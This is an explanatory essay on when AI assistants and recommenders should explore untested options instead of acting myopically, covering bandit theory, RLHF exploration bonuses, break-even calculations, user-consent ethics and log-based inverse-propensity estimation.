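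Under the Bradley–Terry model, how much a developer learns from a user's choice depends on which two answers are offered. Suppose the developer knows that a familiar answer scores 0 and thinks a new one is equally likely to score 1 or −1. Users would prefer the new answer 73% of the time if it scores 1 and 27% of the time if it scores −1. If one user prefers it, the probability that it is the better answer rises from 50% to 73%. The developer would learn nothing from a choice between two answers whose scores it already knows.

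In *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), Xie, Foster and colleagues build exploration into the training objective. They start from a method that trains a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. They add a term that lowers the probability of answers the starting model would typically give, making other answers more likely. They prove that this finds a nearly optimal policy with a reasonable amount of data, even if the starting model hardly ever produces the best answers.

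Such bonuses don't always work as intended. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues that several of them, combined with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, push exploration back towards answers that were already likely under that model. The paper proposes a corrected bonus, which did better than the earlier ones in the paper's tests.

These experiments used reward models in place of people, so they show that a bonus can make learning more efficient but not how users would feel about the added variety. Reward models also tend to disagree most about text unlike anything people have judged, including nonsense. Using a bonus to choose which answers people compare is therefore safer than rewarding the finished model for being unusual.

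### Who bears the cost?

The driver sent to check the back road has an expected trip of 35 minutes instead of 30, and would refuse after seeing the reports. The platform gets the trial by withholding those reports. An assistant's developer does something similar, and is open to the same objection, when it expects the user to reject a suggestion but shows it without saying so. A programmer usually loses only a moment's attention, but is less likely than the driver to notice, because the better suggestion never appears.

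One reply is that people would agree to the rule in advance. In the example of the changing road, trips under the optimal policy average about 26 minutes, including those that check the back road, while selfish drivers take 30 minutes after a bad report. A driver who makes the journey often and takes a fair share of the bad trips is better off under the optimal policy.

This reply doesn't cover someone who makes the trip only once and happens to be the one testing the less certain route. It also fails if the same people keep getting the trials. An uncertainty bonus sends more trials to the users the developer knows least about, such as people who write in a rare programming language. They may also gain the most from the results, but only if they keep using the assistant long enough.

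The theory suggests that platforms can tell users about exploration without ruining it. The users in these models know the rule the platform uses to make recommendations, and they follow its advice anyway. The platform has to hide only the past reports and which recommendations are trials. A navigation app or an assistant could therefore tell its users that it sometimes suggests things in order to learn, and let them opt out. In Li and Duan's 2025 model, the guarantee holds even if half of the drivers get their information elsewhere, so exploration would probably still work if some users opted out.

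A sentence in the terms of service may not be enough, though. For one week in 2012, Facebook changed how many emotional posts 689,003 users saw, to find out whether this affected what they wrote. When Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014, there was a public outcry because nobody had asked the users, and the journal added a note of concern about consent. The measured effects were tiny, so people can object to an experiment even when it does them little harm.

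Some trials are unacceptable even if the expected benefit is large. A coding agent shouldn't test an unfamiliar way of cleaning up a database on a company's only copy, and a chatbot shouldn't try an unproven style of reply on someone who is suicidal. Such failures may be impossible to undo, or may hurt people who never used the assistant. Paying the user doesn't solve this, and Schiffer and Sellke note that payments for initial exploration face regulatory and ethical constraints that vary by problem.

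Medical researchers face the same conflict and have stricter rules. They normally need informed consent, approval from an independent committee, real uncertainty about which treatment is better, and a plan for stopping early if a treatment does harm. A developer could apply similar rules to high-stakes advice and test first with simulated users or paid experts. An agent can also describe an unusual plan and ask for approval before acting. If the user says no, the developer still learns something about what users want, but not whether the plan would have worked.

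## When is the deficit large enough to pay for exploration?

Exploration is worthwhile only if the myopic policy would otherwise miss something valuable. Sometimes users and their situations vary so much that the policy ends up trying every option anyway and misses almost nothing.

### When varied users make exploration unnecessary

Suppose a coding assistant can offer either a short completion or a large rewrite, and it slightly underrates rewrites. In tidy code it offers completions. In very messy code a rewrite still looks better to the assistant, so it offers one and learns how programmers react. If messiness affects the acceptance of rewrites in the same way everywhere, the assistant also corrects its estimate for tidy code from these reactions.

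*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) proves that this can be enough. In its model, each situation has a list of numerical features, an option's expected reward is a weighted sum of them, and the algorithm has to learn a separate set of weights for each option. With two options, the myopic algorithm's total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is the slowest rate any algorithm can achieve.

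The proof needs a condition called covariate diversity. For any weighted sum of the features, the situations in which the sum isn't negative must still spread out in every direction. The algorithm chooses between two options by checking the sign of such a sum, so the condition guarantees that each option looks best in some minimum share of situations, however wrong the current estimates are.

This demanding condition rules out a constant term, a part of the reward that is the same in every situation. With a constant term, the estimate for rewrites could start so low that completions look better in every file, and the assistant would never offer a rewrite. With more than two options, or without the condition, Bastani and colleagues prove only that the myopic algorithm succeeds with some probability.

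*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) relies on a different kind of variety. In its model, all options share one set of weights, and each option's features vary slightly at random in every round. The greedy algorithm updates its estimates in batches, much as Cursor does every couple of hours. Its average regret is then within logarithmic factors of the best any algorithm could achieve on the same problem.

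The myopic algorithm's data can replace the data another algorithm would have collected. If users have reacted to two suggestions, the average of their reactions estimates the reaction to a suggestion whose features lie halfway between them. With enough variation in the suggestions, Y rounds of data can reproduce one reaction to any suggestion. If Y is 1,000, a million rounds of the myopic algorithm's data are at least as informative as a thousand rounds of any other algorithm's. But Y grows with the inverse square of the size of the variations, so if they are half as large, the algorithm requires about four times as much data.

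Ramalingam and colleagues call the assumptions behind such results strong, but the myopic algorithm often does well in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bietti and others in which it outperformed a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

### When users are alike

Without this variety, the myopic policy can often get stuck. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who choose between two products after seeing all earlier reviews. The customers have no personal reasons to choose differently from one another, and a review of one product gives no information about the other.

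Suppose 60% of customers would like product A, 50% would like product B, and each product has one review. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that A's review is negative and B's is positive. A's average rating is then 0, while B's can never fall to 0, so nobody buys A again.

As long as the products are too similar for the initial reviews to show reliably which is better, the chance that nobody ever buys the better one is at least proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of initial reviews per product. A hundred times as many initial reviews may therefore reduce that chance only tenfold. The same lower limit applies if customers are cautious and mark down products with few reviews.

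Banihashem and colleagues also prove a result for customers whose initial beliefs are correct on average. If these customers expect A to satisfy 50% of buyers and B to satisfy 30%, the probability that nobody ever tries B is at least 0.2, the difference between the two expectations.

Reviews of A can raise or lower its estimated lead over B, but on average they leave it at 0.2. Somebody tries B only once the lead has fallen to zero or below. Since the lead can never exceed 1, an average of 0.2 requires at least a 20% chance that it stays positive and nobody ever tries B. B may really be worse in those cases. But if customers' beliefs allow for every combination of values, B is better in some of them, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of customers.

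A small share of optimistic customers largely solves the problem. If 1% of customers judge each product by a sufficiently optimistic reading of its reviews, they buy the neglected product often enough for everyone else to learn from them. Learning takes longer when there are fewer optimists, but this works however cautious the other customers are. This suggests that an assistant could also learn a lot by exploring on a small share of requests.

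### Which conditions does an assistant meet?

An assistant's users and their code vary, but this variation helps only if users' reactions to the suggestions they see also provide information about the suggestions the assistant doesn't show.

Slivkins and colleagues construct a counterexample in which one option has a feature that no other option shares, and its reward depends on the weight of that feature. A suggestion to rename a variable throughout a file might be such an option. The algorithm can't learn the feature's weight from reactions to short completions, however many kinds of programmer provide them. If its estimate of the weight is too low, it never offers the suggestion.

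If the only assumption is that similar options in similar situations have similar rewards, the myopic policy fails on almost every problem, because a reaction to one option gives too little information about very different options. To succeed, the myopic policy seems to need both varied situations and a reward rule simple enough to extrapolate from. None of these theorems applies directly to a language model.

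*RIE-Greedy* (2026) notes earlier warnings that exploration through variety alone may fail when conditions change, and adds that it is hard to check whether situations are varied enough.

Language models have a second source of unplanned exploration, which is random sampling. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model helps to preserve it. If training fully optimises the reward minus this penalty, the probability of each answer is proportional to

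starting probability × e^(ηR),

where R is the answer's estimated reward, between 0 and 1, and η is larger when the penalty is weaker. An answer's probability can't fall below e^(−η) times its starting value. If the starting model gives an answer 1% of the time, it keeps a probability of at least 0.37% at η = 1. At η = 10, the probability could fall to about one in two million.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, under this rule, sampling according to the current estimates is enough to learn efficiently. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a regret bound proportional to ηe^(2η), which is about 7 at η = 1 and almost five billion at η = 10. They find that an algorithm with an uncertainty bonus has the better guarantee when the penalty is weak. In Ferbach and colleagues' model of repeated retraining with very many candidates,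 η rises by 1 in every round, so the protection wears off.

Both papers measure regret against the best policy under the same penalty. If the penalty keeps an excellent answer rare, that policy gives it rarely too, so the regret doesn't include what users lose by not seeing it more often.

The exploration deficit is probably near zero for close variants of common suggestions, but it is more likely to be large for new kinds of suggestion that the model rates as poor in every situation.

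### A break-even rule

Suppose a situation will come up T times, and it takes m trials to find out whether an untested option is better than the usual one. Let q be the probability that it is better, g the average gain per use if so, and c the expected loss per trial. Testing pays if

(T − m) × q × g > m × c.

The left side is the expected gain on the occasions after the test, and the right side is the expected loss during the test. They break even at T = m × (1 + c/(qg)), which gives the 18 occasions in the renaming example. If c is negative, the myopic policy already chooses the option.

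The expected loss c already allows for trials that go well. If each trial of a worse option loses l, then c = (1 − q)l − qg, and the rule simplifies to

T/m > (1 − q)/q × l/g.

For example, suppose an option has a 10% chance of being better, and it loses as much when it is worse as it gains when it is better. The odds against it are 9 to 1, so the situation has to come up more than nine times for every trial for exploration to be worthwhile.

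The number of trials needed depends on how large a gain the developer is looking for. Ten trials are usually enough to distinguish an acceptance rate of 60% from one of 10%. Distinguishing 30% from Cursor's 25% threshold takes about 300 trials to bring the standard error down to half the difference. Detecting a gain half as large generally takes four times as many trials. Each later use also yields half as much, so the break-even point rises eightfold if l stays the same.

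### When findings go out of date

The simple rule counts every later occasion in full. Suppose instead that the discount factor is ρ per occasion, and that a better option stops being better with probability s after each use. Users are still reacting to the option, so the developer notices the change and returns to the usual one. The later occasions are then worth only

1/(1 − ρ(1 − s))

full occasions, and this number replaces T − m in the rule. (This ignores discounting during the test itself, which matters little if the test is short.) If ρ is 0.999, discounting alone leaves 1,000 occasions. If the option also stays better for 1,000 occasions on average, the combined figure is about 500.

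Change can also make a rejected option good, which is a reason to test it again. Suppose a rejected suggestion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming popular each time its situation comes up. If the situation comes up 400 times a day, the suggestion takes 250 days on average to become popular. At the renaming example's loss of 0.15 per trial, another test of ten trials loses 1.5 in total if programmers still dislike the suggestion.

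If the developer repeats the test every n occasions, the tests cost 1.5/n per occasion. Once the suggestion has become popular, the next test is n/2 occasions away on average, and each of those occasions forgoes a gain of 0.35. The total loss is smallest at

n = √(2 × 1.5/(0.00001 × 0.35)) ≈ 930.

The developer should therefore repeat the test about every two days. If the suggestion were a hundred times less likely to become popular, the best interval would be ten times as long.

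### When testing pays and when it doesn't

The following cases are made up. The first two involve a suggestion with a 10% chance of a 30% acceptance rate and a 90% chance of a 20% rate. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the suggestion gains 0.05 per use on average at the 30% rate and loses 0.05 at the 20% rate. The other two involve a new method for a coding agent, with a 30% chance of saving two minutes per use and a 70% chance of wasting ten.

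| Case | Trials | Later uses that count | Expected gain | Expected loss in trials | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion for a common situation (12,000 occasions) | 300 | 11,700 | 58.5 | 12 | Yes |
| Same suggestion in a rare programming language (1,000 occasions) | 300 | 700 | 3.5 | 12 | No |
| New agent method (1,000 occasions) | 40 | 960 | 576 minutes | 256 minutes | Yes |
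| Same method, but a new model makes the result useless after 200 uses | 40 | 200 | 120 minutes | 256 minutes | No |

For the rare language, the developer could combine trials from several similar languages if a suggestion that works in one probably works in the others.

Now suppose the agent's new method also has a 1 in 10,000 chance per use of destroying data that would take 50,000 minutes (about 100 working days) to replace. The average loss from this risk is five minutes per use, so the method is harmful even if it normally saves two minutes. But there is a 99.6% chance that 40 trials would produce no accident, and the developer would probably adopt the method.

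It takes about 30,000 uses without an accident to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. At a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, that many uses would cause three accidents on average. The break-even rule can't justify this test, because it applies only if a manageable number of trials reveals whether the option is better.

A limit on users' average loss doesn't solve the problem. *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2025) studies a recommender that may explore only if each user's expected reward is at least that of a default option. In its example, the default is worth 0, one untried option is worth 2 on average and another is worth −1. The recommender may choose the first untried option with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, because the mix is worth 0 on average, the same as the default.

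This rule allows a tiny chance of a disaster as long as the average is high enough. It can also forbid harmless trials. If Tab's only alternative to the renaming suggestion is to show nothing, Tab has no better option to offset the expected loss of 0.05, so it can never test the suggestion. A developer needs a separate limit on the worst outcome of a single trial, and should apply it before calculating any averages.

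### Why not use the price of anarchy?

The price of anarchy describes only the worst case, so it is a poor guide to whether exploration is worthwhile. Even a ratio measured on the assistant itself can lead someone to misidentify the problem.

Suppose the myopic policy earns 0.001 per occasion in one situation, where the best policy would earn 0.01. The ratio of best to myopic is 10, but if the situation comes up 50 times a day, the daily loss is only 0.45. In another situation, the myopic policy earns 0.40 and the best policy would earn 0.44. The ratio is only 1.1, but at 100,000 occasions a day, the daily loss is 4,000. When the myopic policy shows nothing and earns 0, as in the renaming example, the ratio is not meaningful.

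The value lost per period avoids these problems. It is

number of occasions × probability that a withheld option is better × gain per use.

Banihashem and colleagues calculate their customers' loss the same way, by multiplying the chance of getting stuck by the difference in quality and the number of customers. For the renaming suggestion, the loss is 400 × 0.2 × 0.35 = 28 a day, or the reward for about 37 accepted suggestions.

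A developer can compare this figure with the cost of exploration, including the engineers' time. Suppose building a system for running trials costs as much as 10,000 accepted suggestions are worth, or 7,500 in reward. At 28 a day, the gain from one such suggestion would take 268 days to cover that cost. The gain from a hundred would take less than three days. Exploration can therefore be worthwhile for an assistant as a whole even if no single suggestion would justify it.

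### Estimating the inputs

The number of occasions is the easiest input to estimate. If the assistant logs every request, including those where it shows nothing, the developer can count how often a situation comes up. The number of later uses also depends on how soon a new model or product change will make the result useless.

The values of q and g are harder to estimate because nobody has tried the options in question. The best guide is the record of earlier tests in which the developer tried suggestions that the model had rated too low to show. That record shows how many of them turned out to be better, and by how much.

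A developer without such a record can create one by showing withheld suggestions on a small share of requests. For an assistant with Tab's 400 million requests a day, 0.01% of requests would provide 40,000 trials, enough to test 4,000 kinds of withheld suggestion ten times each, provided that each kind comes up often enough. If all of them resembled the renaming suggestion, the expected loss would be 2,000 units of reward a day, equal to the reward from about 2,700 accepted suggestions.

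The developer can estimate q from the share of suggestions that pass, but must allow for errors in the test. In the renaming example, about 95% of good suggestions and 1.3% of bad ones pass a ten-trial test. If only 1% of the 4,000 suggestions are good, about 38 good ones pass, along with 51 bad ones. The developer would then need to test these again before relying on them.

### What logs can reveal

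If an assistant already shows some options at random, we can use its logs to estimate how a different policy would have done. Suppose it offers rewrites to expert programmers more often than to beginners. Of 100,000 occasions, 60,000 involve beginners, who see a rewrite with probability 0.02, and 40,000 involve experts, who see one with probability 0.2. Beginners accept 120 of the 1,200 rewrites they see (10%), and experts accept 3,200 of 8,000 (40%).

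Together they accept 3,320 of 9,200 rewrites, or 36%. Experts account for most of the rewrites shown but only 40% of the occasions, so this rate overrepresents them. A developer who overlooks this might offer everyone a rewrite every time, because 36% is well above Cursor's 25% threshold.

An inverse-propensity estimate corrects for this. The propensity is the probability that the assistant showed the option, and the method divides each acceptance by it. A beginner's acceptance counts as 1/0.02 = 50 and an expert's as 1/0.2 = 5. The estimated acceptance rate, if everyone saw a rewrite every time, is

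(120 × 50 + 3,200 × 5)/100,000 = 22%.

The standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the rate is almost certainly below the threshold. The developer should offer rewrites to experts but not to beginners.

If the assistant had never shown beginners a rewrite, their propensity would be 0 and there would be no acceptances to weight. From the experts' reactions, the developer could still tell that the overall rate is between 16% and 76%, depending on how beginners would react. A larger log wouldn't narrow this range. The developer could use a model to predict the beginners' reactions from the experts', but would need data from beginners to check the prediction.

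Raghavan and colleagues make the same point about algorithms. If an algorithm chooses at random in every round, its log can be used to simulate any other algorithm, and the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the smallest probability it gives any option. An option with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is tried once every 10,000 rounds on average. The method fails if the algorithm always makes the same choice in the same situation, so their result about the myopic algorithm has to rely on random variation in the situations instead.

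Choosing at random in a small share of rounds guarantees every option a minimum probability of being chosen. Under the common ε-greedy rule, which *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) analyses, the algorithm picks at random among all K options in a share ε of rounds and otherwise takes the favourite. With five options and ε = 1%, each option other than the favourite has a 0.2% chance of being chosen in a given round. The paper proves that, with such a minimum and stable conditions, the average result for each option converges to its true value.

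It is easier to randomise whether a language model shows a kind of suggestion than to randomise the suggestion's exact text. The test of the renaming suggestion, for example, shows it on a random 1% of occasions. The log should record the probability of showing a suggestion (its propensity) when the decision is made, because a model that changes every two hours may soon give the same suggestion a different probability.

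Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm, Greedy-First, that limits exploration to cases that need it. It starts with the myopic policy and keeps checking whether each option is getting enough data from sufficiently varied situations. If one isn't, the algorithm switches to a standard exploring method. The developer can also use a failed check to decide whether to test that option or drop it. To run this check on an assistant, the developer would need a list of the kinds of suggestion it could make, including those it never shows.

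| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| A single failed trial could do serious harm that nobody can undo | Don't test the option on real users, even if the average gain looks large |
| The option is a close variant of ones that users already see | Don't pay for extra exploration |
| Users have reacted to the option many times and like it only slightly less than the usual one | Change how training uses the reactions; more trials won't help |
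| The option is new in kind, and (T − m)qg is greater than mc | Run m trials, then keep it or drop it |
| The option is new in kind, but the situation is too rare or changes too fast | Skip the test, or combine trials from similar situations |
| The option failed an earlier test, but users or the product keep changing | Test it again at intervals |
| The developer can't estimate q or g | Show a small random sample of withheld options for a limited time |
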